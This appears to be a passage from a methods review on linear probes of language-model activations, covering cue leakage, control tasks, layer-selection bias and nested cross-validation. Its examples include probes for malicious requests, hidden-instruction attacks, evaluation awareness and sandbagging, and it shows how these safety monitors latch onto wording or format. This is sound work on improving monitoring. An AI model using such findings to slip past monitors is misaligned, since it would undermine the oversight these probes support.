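Hewitt and Liang's control tasks can detect leakage between paraphrases, but not a shortcut like this phrase. For the 500 prompts, a control task would assign each scenario a random label shared by its five paraphrases. Under a random row split, the control probe would score almost as well as the real one, so selectivity (the difference between them) would be close to zero, revealing the leak. Under a grouped split, the control probe would score 50%, but if the phrase marks every harmful prompt, the real probe would score 100%. Selectivity would then be 50 points even if d were zero.

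The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) interprets high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property, but in this example the activations may encode only the phrase. Low selectivity is also ambiguous, because activations can help with a random task if they identify the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that they can't help. The paper tested a probing method that scored 74.5% on a control task with random word labels, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech.

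Shuffled labels have the same limitation. In *From Encoding to Generation*, probes trained on shuffled labels scored 10.6%, about chance, although word frequencies alone were enough to score 54.6%. Shuffling labels by whole scenario gives a valid p-value for whether a probe beats chance on new scenarios. But it breaks every link between the prompts and their labels, including the link between phrase and label, so it can't show what the probe detected.

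A restricted shuffle is more useful when the researcher suspects a particular cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copies activations from a model's written reasoning into another run and trains probes to predict whether the copying leads to the right answer. Copying works more often from early positions, so a probe could score well by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes had a higher AUROC than their controls, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, so they distinguish success from failure at the same position.

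For the 500 prompts, the team could shuffle labels separately among rows with the phrase and rows without it. Within each group, all rows have the same label, so the shuffle would change nothing and the control would score exactly as well as the real probe. The team would then know that it can't use this dataset to separate the phrase from harmfulness.

### Finding out whether the probe uses the cue

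A text baseline shows that a cue is available, but the probe may not use it. The activation at a given layer and token may carry little information about the phrase and a lot about harmfulness. The table gives the expected accuracy for the 500 prompts in the two extreme cases, assuming little noise.

| Check | Activations carry only the phrase | Activations carry only harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, grouped by scenario | 100% | 100% |
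| Probe, leave-one-domain-out | 100% | 100% |
| Text-only baseline | 100% | 100% |
| Probe trained on a random label for each scenario, grouped split | 50% | 50% |
| Original probe on new prompts where the phrase contradicts the label | 0% | 100% |

Only the last check distinguishes the two cases. It requires new prompts, such as harmless requests that contain the phrase and harmful ones that don't. If the activations carry both kinds of information, the result depends on which is stronger. When c and d are perpendicular, a difference-of-means probe gives a row a score of about y·D + x·C, where D and C are the squared lengths of d and c. In a contradictory row, x = −y, so the score is about y·(D − C) and the probe is right only if D is larger than C.

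Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, ran a test of this kind on probes for malicious requests. They first showed that short word sequences were an available cue. A naive Bayes classifier that counted these sequences scored 84% to 100%, mostly above 95%, while the probes exceeded 98%. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the malicious prompts but keep the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Across three models and four datasets, the probes labelled only 8% to 37% of these harmless prompts as benign.

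In a final test, GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions of prompts from two of the datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, paraphrasing raised the probe's accuracy on the harmless AdvBench prompts from 20.6% to 96.0%. Since both wordings were harmless, the probe must have reacted to the form of the request.

The recovery may partly reflect a tendency to label unfamiliar prompts benign. When Wang and colleagues trained a probe for the same model on another set of malicious questions, it flagged only 15.2% of the original AdvBench prompts. Paraphrasing harmful prompts in the same way would help test this explanation, because a probe that detects harm should still flag them.

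Removing cues is another option, though the result can be hard to interpret. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports AUROC losses of 8 to 38 points after filtering out textual evidence of sandbagging, sycophancy or bias. In *The Illusion of Intent*, removing highly predictive words lowered AUROC for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10. A probe that had only lost its cue would score about 0.5, so this one ranked the prompts backwards. Either the remaining text already contained a cue for the opposite label, or removing the words created one.

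### Crossing format with label

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) varies format and context separately. Datasets for evaluation-awareness probes usually contrast benchmark questions with casual user prompts, so format and label coincide. Devbunova added the two missing combinations. The casual evaluation prompts are the opening turns of dialogues from MuTual, a test of conversational reasoning. The deployment prompts in benchmark format are user requests that a language model rewrote as multiple-choice or structured word problems.

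One probe was trained only on the usual contrast, with prompt lengths matched, and another was trained on all four sets. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Prompts | Format | Context | Usual contrast | All four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Benchmark | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening turns from MuTual | Casual | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
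| User requests | Casual | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten user requests | Benchmark | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe classified prompts by format in every row, and tone made no difference. When user requests were rewritten in academic language without a benchmark's structure, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluation.

Two of the labels are debatable, however. The opening turn of a dialogue may contain no sign that it comes from a test. A request rewritten as a four-option question does look like a test, so a model could reasonably classify it as one. The results show that the probe tracks format, but the model might still represent being tested and infer it from the format. Devbunova doesn't claim that models lack evaluation awareness.

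The second probe tests whether the activations contain anything besides format. If all four combinations are equally common in training, x averages zero within each class, so the phrase or format cancels out of a difference-of-means probe and w is proportional to d. A probe can therefore fail on contradictory prompts after ordinary training and succeed on them after crossed training, as Devbunova's did.

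The second probe's success is still weak evidence for a general representation of evaluation. Each of the four sets has its own recognisable source, and the 80/20 split put prompts from every set in both the training and test data. The probe could have learned to distinguish MuTual from user chats and original benchmark questions from rewritten ones. The rewritten requests are also variants of the originals and have the same label. The probe classified all 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as deployment, although both are benchmarks. Holding out the sources of both evaluation and deployment prompts would be a better test.

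### When the dataset is the label

Sometimes the existing data don't allow format and label to be crossed. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen3-14B for three kinds of reasoning, using 250 questions from a single dataset for each: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction, and αNLI for abduction (choosing the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, the probe was 100% accurate. A probe for the source dataset was necessarily just as accurate, because the two sets of labels are identical.

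Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to predict each activation from the source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the model's reply. They subtracted the prediction and trained new probes on what remained. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. They conclude that format explains the entire separation.

The result doesn't support that conclusion, because the regression included the source dataset. Each reasoning type comes from a single dataset, so subtracting each dataset's average activation also subtracts each reasoning type's average. Once three equally large classes have the same average, the best logistic regression on those data ignores the activations. Accuracy would therefore have fallen to chance even if the original probe had detected real differences in reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove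 genuine signal, and leave an analysis without the source dataset to future work. They also found that accuracy stayed nearly perfect for the two datasets with four answer options, so the number of options can't be the only cue.

A researcher can't tell from these data whether the model represents kinds of reasoning separately. Leave-one-dataset-out testing wouldn't help, because holding out LogiQA would remove every example of deduction from training. The researcher would need several datasets for each kind of reasoning, or one dataset that contains all three kinds in the same format.

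### Probes that outperform text baselines on misleading wording

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) built most of their data to break such links. They probed for whether a user's request would require an AI agent to get outside information, do further processing, or change an external system. These three yes-or-no labels give eight classes. Half of the training requests came from 100 scenario families, each with one request for every class, so that recognising the scenario can't reveal the label. Every family stayed on one side of the split. The team with the 500 prompts could do the same by writing a harmful and a harmless version of every scenario and using each phrase and format equally often in both.

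On 920 test requests, probes on four models got all three labels right 92.5% to 94.8% of the time, compared with 83.3% to 86.0% for the text baselines, which included word counts, character sequences and an embedding model. Choo and colleagues then tested the probes and baselines on 220 requests with misleading wording. In one, the user gives the number of cables listed in a report called "Current Stock" and asks for that number. The title suggests a need to look up current inventory, but the answer is in the request. The probes scored 58% to 62% on these requests and the baselines 36% to 39%.

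The probes must therefore have used information that the baselines missed. But they scored 30 to 34 points lower than on the ordinary test, so misleading wording still affected them. The other half of the training data came from an earlier collection in which some classes were tied to particular benchmarks and styles, so the probes may have learned some of those cues. The choice of test requests may also have favoured the probes. One language model wrote the requests, and Choo and colleagues kept only those that passed another model's checks, which included predicting the labels independently. This selection favours requests that language models interpret correctly, and the probes, unlike word counts, can use a language model's interpretation.

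## Choosing a layer without using the test scenarios

A layer sweep trains one probe per layer and compares their scores. Researchers use it to pick the layer for a probe, or to say where in the model a property becomes readable. If they pick the layer with the highest test score and report that score, the result is partly luck. If the split leaks, the highest-scoring layer may also be one that identifies the scenario rather than one that carries the property.

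### How much luck adds to the best score

Suppose the test fold has 100 independent rows, half of them positive, and no layer carries any information about the property. Each layer's accuracy varies around 0.50 with a standard error of 0.05. If the 32 layers make independent errors, the best one will score about 0.50 + 2.07 × 0.05 = 0.60, because the highest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. If the 100 rows instead come from 20 scenarios, the standard error is 0.087, as calculated earlier, and the best layer will score about 0.68.

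The last two columns of the table give the accuracy that a probe with no signal exceeds only 5% of the time.

| Test data | Standard error | Average score of the best of 32 layers | 5% threshold, one layer fixed in advance | 5% threshold, best of 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent rows | 0.050 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 100 rows from 20 scenarios | 0.087 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 500 rows from 100 scenarios, five folds combined | 0.039 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

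A researcher who applied the single-layer threshold to all 32 layers would find at least one "significant" layer 81% of the time.

The layers of a real model are not independent, because each layer adds its output to the activation it receives. Neighbouring layers therefore have similar activations, and their probes tend to misclassify the same rows. If the accuracies of every pair of layers have correlation r, the best layer's expected excess over 0.50 is multiplied by √(1 − r). With r = 0.8, the expected best score falls from 0.60 to 0.55 for independent rows and from 0.68 to 0.58 for grouped rows.

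The sweep in *From Behavior to Mechanism* suggests an even higher correlation between layers' errors. Its probe predicts whether a 70-billion-parameter Llama model will answer a request or ask for clarification. Balanced accuracy is between 0.83 and 0.87 at all 11 layers tested from layer 36 to layer 76. With 100 rows, the best and worst of 11 equally good layers would typically differ by about 0.11 if their errors were independent. The range of 0.04 corresponds to a correlation of nearly 0.9. The peak of 0.866 is therefore at most about 0.02 too high, but any of the 11 layers could have come first with another 100 requests.

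### Choosing the layer inside the training data

Nested cross-validation removes this optimism by choosing the layer without the rows that supply the reported score. For a claim about new scenarios, the steps are:

1. Divide the scenarios into outer folds and hold one fold out.
2. Divide the remaining scenarios into inner folds. For every combination of layer and penalty, train on all inner folds but one, score the probe on the one left out, and average over the inner folds.
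3. Take the combination with the highest average and retrain it on all the scenarios outside the outer test fold.
4. Score this probe once on the outer test fold.
5. Repeat for every outer fold. Report the average of the scores from step 4 and list the layers chosen.

For a claim about new domains, both loops hold out domains instead of scenarios. With five outer folds, five inner folds, 32 layers and one penalty, the procedure trains 805 probes. Holding out one of 17 datasets at a time in both loops raises this to 8,721, which is still practical for logistic regression because the language model has to process each prompt only once.

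The reported average measures the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, not a single layer. To get a probe for use, the researcher runs steps 2 and 3 on all the data. If the outer folds choose very different layers, the data don't support a claim about where the property is readable, even if the average score is good.

The inner loop should hold out the same kind of unit as the outer one. Some truth probes described earlier were nearly perfect on affirmative statements from layer 4 onward but ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards until layer 10. Inner folds made only of affirmative statements would show hardly any difference between these early layers and the middle ones. The difference could show up if the inner folds held out whole datasets that included both kinds of statement.

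With only three or four domains, the inner averages are too noisy to choose among 32 layers. The researcher can instead fix a layer in advance, such as one halfway through the model, or average the probes' scores over a range of layers. A fixed layer needs no correction if the researcher chose it before seeing any test scores. The same rule applies to anything else the researcher varies, such as token positions, penalties and random seeds, because each option tried is another chance to get a high score by luck.

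### A permutation test for the best layer

A researcher who reports the full sweep can use the permutation test described earlier for grouped rows to check whether the highest accuracy could be due to chance, provided the test repeats the search over layers as well as the training. For each shuffle, the researcher trains probes at every layer on the same shuffled labels and records only the highest accuracy. The p-value depends on how many of these maxima are at least as high as the maximum with the real labels.

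Because the shuffled sweeps use the real activations, the test allows for the correlation between layers. Any layer that scores above the 95th percentile of the shuffled maxima is significant at the 5% level, after correction for the search over layers.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* instead tests each layer separately. It chooses only the penalty in its inner loop, then compares each layer's accuracy with 200 shuffled runs. From layer 16 onward, the real accuracy beats all 200, so p is about 0.005. Multiplying by the 20 layers tested gives about 0.10, which would not be significant. This correction is too strict for layers this similar, and 200 shuffles can't produce an uncorrected p-value below about 0.005. If the study used the same shuffles at every layer, it could compare the real accuracy with each shuffle's highest accuracy across layers. That would probably give a corrected p-value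 of about 0.005 without further training, since shuffled probes are unlikely to reach 0.866 at any layer.

### Selecting on a leaky split, and on the wrong data

In the 500 prompts, paraphrases share a label, so a layer that identifies scenarios clearly but carries no information about harmfulness could score 99.9% on a random row split. It could beat a layer that carries information about harmfulness but doesn't separate the scenarios well. When paired prompts have opposite labels, the leak instead lowers scores, most of all at layers that clearly distinguish one pair from another. Neither ranking shows which layer would work best on new scenarios.

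*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* shows that a clean split may not be enough either. Yen also tested whether the NQ-Swap probe transferred to a different task. Yen gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct biographies with one year changed and told it to break each biography into single claims and correct any errors. The model restored the original year in 108 claims and copied the changed year in 62. Yen calls this comparison the matched control because the texts and instructions were the same for both groups.

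An earlier version of the analysis chose the layer using two rules, held-out accuracy on NQ-Swap and the ratio of between-class to within-class variance. Both rules used a random row split and led to layer 20. On the matched control, the probe's AUROC was 0.63 at layer 20 and 0.98 at layer 28, the last layer.

The row split had pushed accuracy far below chance at layer 8, but fixing that leak would not have led to layer 28. When Yen kept both versions of each example together, average held-out accuracy over 20 splits was still higher at layer 20 (0.88) than at layer 28 (0.82). Held-out NQ-Swap accuracy measures how well a layer separates the two classes in question-answering passages, and the best layer for that may not be the best for claims about biographies. Yen cites *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization* (Uselis and Oh, 2025) for the more general point that layers chosen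 by accuracy can transfer poorly to data from another distribution.

The 0.98 isn't a good reason to choose layer 28 either, because it is the highest of 21 scores on the same data that the study reports. A researcher who adopted layer 28 would need to test it on another set of claims to find out how well it works.

### Comparing a transferred probe with random directions

An AUROC of 0.98 seems too high to be luck, even after a search over 21 layers, and a permutation test supports this. Yen shuffled the claims' labels 2,000 times and compared the highest AUROC across layers 8 to 28 in each shuffle with the highest from the real labels. The p-value was 0.0005, the smallest that 2,000 shuffles can give.

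That test shows that the probe's scores are related to the labels at some layer. It doesn't show that training on NQ-Swap caused this, because a random direction might also separate the two groups of claims. Yen therefore scored the same claims with 1,000 random directions per layer. At layer 28, the middle 95% of these directions had AUROCs between 0.09 and 0.91.

| Layer | NQ-Swap probe, AUROC on the matched control | 97.5th percentile of random directions |
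|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| 23 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 25 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 28 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

Random directions usually have an AUROC close to 0.5, but not when the two groups are far apart. Let Δ be the squared distance between the groups' average activations and V the variance within a group, summed over all dimensions. If the groups have equal, normally distributed noise that isn't concentrated in a few dimensions, a random direction has an AUROC of about Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z has mean 0 and variance Δ/(2V) across directions. When Δ is 1% of V, 95% of random directions score between about 0.44 and 0.56. A range of 0.09 to 0.91 implies that Δ is nearly as large as V. The activations for the two groups of claims therefore differ so much that most random directions partly separate them, and chance determines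 which group scores higher.

Probes that Yen trained directly on the claims support this reading, with AUROCs of 0.98 to 1.00 on the matched control at every layer. They did just as well at separating claims from two versions of the biographies unrelated to the conflict, so easy separation is not specific to the conflict.

Yen then compared the probe with 2,000 new random directions per layer and corrected for testing 21 layers with the Holm method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 21, the next smallest by 20 and so on. The result depended on how the random directions were drawn.

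| Source of the random directions | Layer 28, uncorrected p | Layer 28, corrected p | Significant layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal variance in all dimensions | 0.001 | 0.02 | 28 |
| Covariance of the NQ-Swap activations | not given | 0.01 | 28 |
| Covariance of the claims' activations | 0.007 | 0.15 | None |

The last choice is the most demanding because it favours directions in which the claims themselves vary. A fourth comparison used 100 probes trained on shuffled NQ-Swap labels. It couldn't have been significant at any layer, because its smallest possible p-value is about 0.01, which becomes about 0.21 when multiplied by 21.

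Before running these comparisons, Yen decided that the probe must beat them at half the layers or more to support a claim that most layers carry a transferable signal, and it did not. Even layer 28 is hard to interpret, because the software applies a final normalisation there that changes the scale of the activations, and because the probe might be detecting the model's next-token prediction instead of a conflict. Yen also withdrew an earlier claim about the smallest model in which the probe transfers, because the claim rested on comparing three models at one selected layer.

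The probe's AUROC at each layer was stable when Yen regenerated all the claims, with a standard deviation of at most 0.025 over five repetitions. This stability doesn't show that the score has anything to do with training, because a fixed random direction would be about as stable. Repeating the experiment with new outputs from the same biographies measures only the noise in the score.

### Which data choose the layer in published studies

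Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe three methods for choosing settings when the test domain is meant to be new. A researcher can use held-out rows from the training domains, hold out each training domain in turn, or use data from the test domain. They call the last method an oracle and ask researchers to label such results clearly. Choosing layer 20 by its score on NQ-Swap follows the first method, and nested leave-one-domain-out testing follows the second.

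*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* chose the layers for its headline scores using the same benchmark it tested on, the Situational Awareness Dataset, which measures what models know about their own circumstances. From its 480 probes, it picked the layer with the highest AUROC on part of that benchmark for each of the six training datasets. The six scores it reports range from 0.642 to 0.829. It also used the benchmark to set the threshold for calling a prompt a test.

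The study's preferred probe scored 0.816 at layer 23, compared with 0.517 for a random probe at the same layer. This comparison doesn't correct for the search over layers. A fairer control would draw a random direction at each of the 80 layers and keep the best. If random directions vary as widely in this model as in Yen's data, the best would score far above 0.517. The results on other collections of prompts are better evidence because the researchers didn't use them to choose the layer or the threshold, though they did use them to choose among their six probes.

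They also infer from the sweep that evaluation awareness is most distinct in layers 23 and 24, where four of the six best probes lie. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate experiments would be, because every probe's layer was chosen using the same test prompts.

#### An approximate nested choice for malicious prompts

Fomin also used test domains to choose layers, though probably with less effect on the main conclusion. For Gemma and the two Qwen models, Fomin used the layer and token position with the highest LODO accuracy across all datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin kept layer 31 as a default even though layer 27 scored slightly higher. Choosing a layer by its LODO accuracy can inflate the LODO result, so the reported gap between cross-validation and LODO may be too small for Gemma and Qwen.

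For Llama, Fomin gives the accuracy on every dataset for seven combinations of layer and position. This is enough to approximate a nested choice, where each dataset is scored at the layer and position with the highest accuracy on the other 16. The table shows how the averages, weighted by dataset size, change without LLMail or BIPIA, two of the datasets with hidden instructions.

| Layer and token | All 17 datasets | Without LLMail | Without BIPIA |
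|---|---|---|---|
| 31, end of user message | 81.8% | 82.9% | 85.0% |
| 31, last token of prompt | 78.9% | 84.1% | 81.5% |
| 27, end of user message | 82.3% | 82.1% | 86.0% |
| 27, last token of prompt | 76.5% | 82.0% | 80.9% |
| 25, end of user message | 74.2% | 74.4% | 84.2% |
| 23, end of user message | 71.9% | 73.5% | 82.6% |
| 19, end of user message | 71.6% | 73.0% | 82.3% |

Layer 27 at the end of the user message is the best choice overall, and it remains the best when any single dataset except LLMail is left out. Without LLMail, the best choice is layer 31 at the last token, but that probe detects only 29.1% of LLMail's attacks, while the layer 27 probe detects 84.0%. Choosing the layer and position with each test dataset left out therefore gives a weighted accuracy of about 77.1% instead of 82.3%. Fixing the position and choosing only the layer this way gives about 81.1%.

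This is an approximation, because in a full nested test the probes used for the choice would also have been trained without the held-out dataset. But it shows that almost all of the optimistic bias from a search can come from one domain, which a standard error calculated from 105,000 prompts wouldn't reveal.

The table also weakens any claim about the layer at which malicious intent becomes readable. At the end of the user message, accuracy seems to jump from 74.2% at layer 25 to 82.3% at layer 27. Most of the jump comes from BIPIA, where accuracy rises from 14.2% to 59.9%. Without BIPIA, accuracy at all five layers is between 82.3% and 86.0%.

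#### Separate validation data and preregistration

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) studies probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers read activations from one fixed layer in the middle of the model. They trained each probe design with 100 random seeds, then used validation data to choose a seed and a threshold. The validation data contained only short prompts, while the test data also included long prompts, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks. No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets.

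Choosing a random seed raises the same problem as choosing a layer, since a researcher could train 100 probes with different seeds and report the best test score. Choosing the seed on validation data reduced the test loss, a weighted error rate, by an average of 0.008 (median 0.003) compared with the middle-ranked seed on that data. The best seed on the test data was often much better than the chosen one. Some of that advantage is luck, but the validation data may also be too unlike the test data to identify good seeds. Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mix of validation data might help.

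This keeps test results out of the choice of seed but not the choice of design. Kramár and colleagues picked the design for their later experiments after comparing test results. The effect is probably small, because they didn't pick the design with the lowest test error. They preferred one with an error of 2.64% to one with 2.50% because the first design's results varied less.

The strictest way to fix a layer is to preregister it, which means publishing the analysis plan before collecting the data. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) asked why language models attribute kinder motives to a whistleblower than people do. They trained a probe for each of four motives on 70 everyday events, each written in four versions that differed only in the stated motive. They then compared the probes' readings of Gemma 4 12B with the ratings the model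 was about to give.

Wu and Shi selected the layers in a pilot and fixed them, along with the rule for deciding between hypotheses, before generating the data for the main run. All the selected layers passed the same checks again. For duty, the model's rating exceeded the probe's reading by 0.49 on their scale when the whistleblower reported internally (95% interval 0.28 to 0.70). They computed such intervals by resampling the 70 events and retraining the probe each time, so the intervals include variation from the choice of training events, which a bootstrap over test scenarios with a fixed probe leaves out.

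The main run tested the layers on new rows from the same scenario. Each condition had 200 new respondents, invented people with different ages, genders and student status, who read the same whistleblowing story as in the pilot. The results matched the pilot to within 0.02, which is good evidence that the pilot results were not due to luck in sampling respondents. They don't show whether the layers work for other stories. To test that, the researchers would have to apply the same layers to other stories without choosing again.

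### Does the first readable layer move?

To locate a property, researchers often train a probe at each layer and report the first layer where its score passes some threshold. If prompts from the same scenario appear in both the training and test sets, this layer can be too early or too late. It can be too early when those prompts share a label, because the probe can pass the threshold by recognising the scenario before the model has computed the property. If the prompts have opposite labels, recognising the scenario can instead lower the score until a later layer, where the property's signal is strong enough to outweigh the scenario's.

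In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained small looped transformers to follow a chain of links, a task where the correct answer is known at every step. Each prompt lists the links of a cycle of 16 nodes in shuffled order, then gives a starting node and a number of hops. The model has to name the node it reaches. For every layer and every hop, a linear probe predicts the node reached at that hop. A hop counts as readable once the probe's accuracy exceeds that of a probe with shuffled labels by at least 0.5.

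In a model with a four-layer block applied eight times, successive hops became readable a few layers apart. An ordinary 32-layer transformer trained with a lower learning rate also solved the task, but in the four-hop version only the starting node was readable for the first 25 layers. All four hops became readable between layers 26 and 30.

Each list of links has five questions. The earlier probes were trained and tested on a random split of the 25,000 questions, so nearly every test question had a related question in the training set, as in the set of 500 prompts. The split for the later probes keeps each list's five questions together, with 4,000 prompts for training and 1,000 for testing.

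The leak is probably much weaker here than in the 500 prompts. Two questions about the same cycle have the same answer after a given number of hops only if they start from the same node, which happens one time in 16. About 19% of test questions had such a match in training. A probe that answered only those correctly and guessed on the rest would have an accuracy of about 0.24, which is too low for a hop to be counted as readable. The activations also have only 256 dimensions for 5,000 prompts, so it would be difficult for a linear probe to identify individual prompts. On an untrained looped model, probe accuracy under the random split stayed within 0.008 of chance, which is consistent with a weak leak.

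Only one looped model can be compared directly, because Sesodia and colleagues probed it under both splits. However, the earlier probes read its activations only at the end of each pass through the block, every four layers, while the later ones read every layer. A hop that becomes readable at layer 9 would first appear at layer 12 in the earlier results, even if the split made no difference. A shift of up to three layers therefore wouldn't show that the split had an effect.

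The same difference affects how long a hop stays readable. Sesodia and colleagues measured this as the number of further passes for which a hop's score stays above half its peak. The average was 1.7 passes for four models under the random split and 2.6 for the one model probed again with separate prompts. The number of layers read, the split and the set of models all changed between these two averages.

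The main contrast between looped and ordinary transformers doesn't depend on this comparison, because Sesodia and colleagues probed both kinds at the lower learning rate with training and test prompts kept apart. Some of their other comparisons mix the two splits. For example, the results for the ordinary model that failed to learn the task still come from the random split, where at most one hop became readable. To isolate the effect of the split, they could train probes for both splits on the same activations at the same layers, then resample whole prompts to see how much the first readable layer varies.
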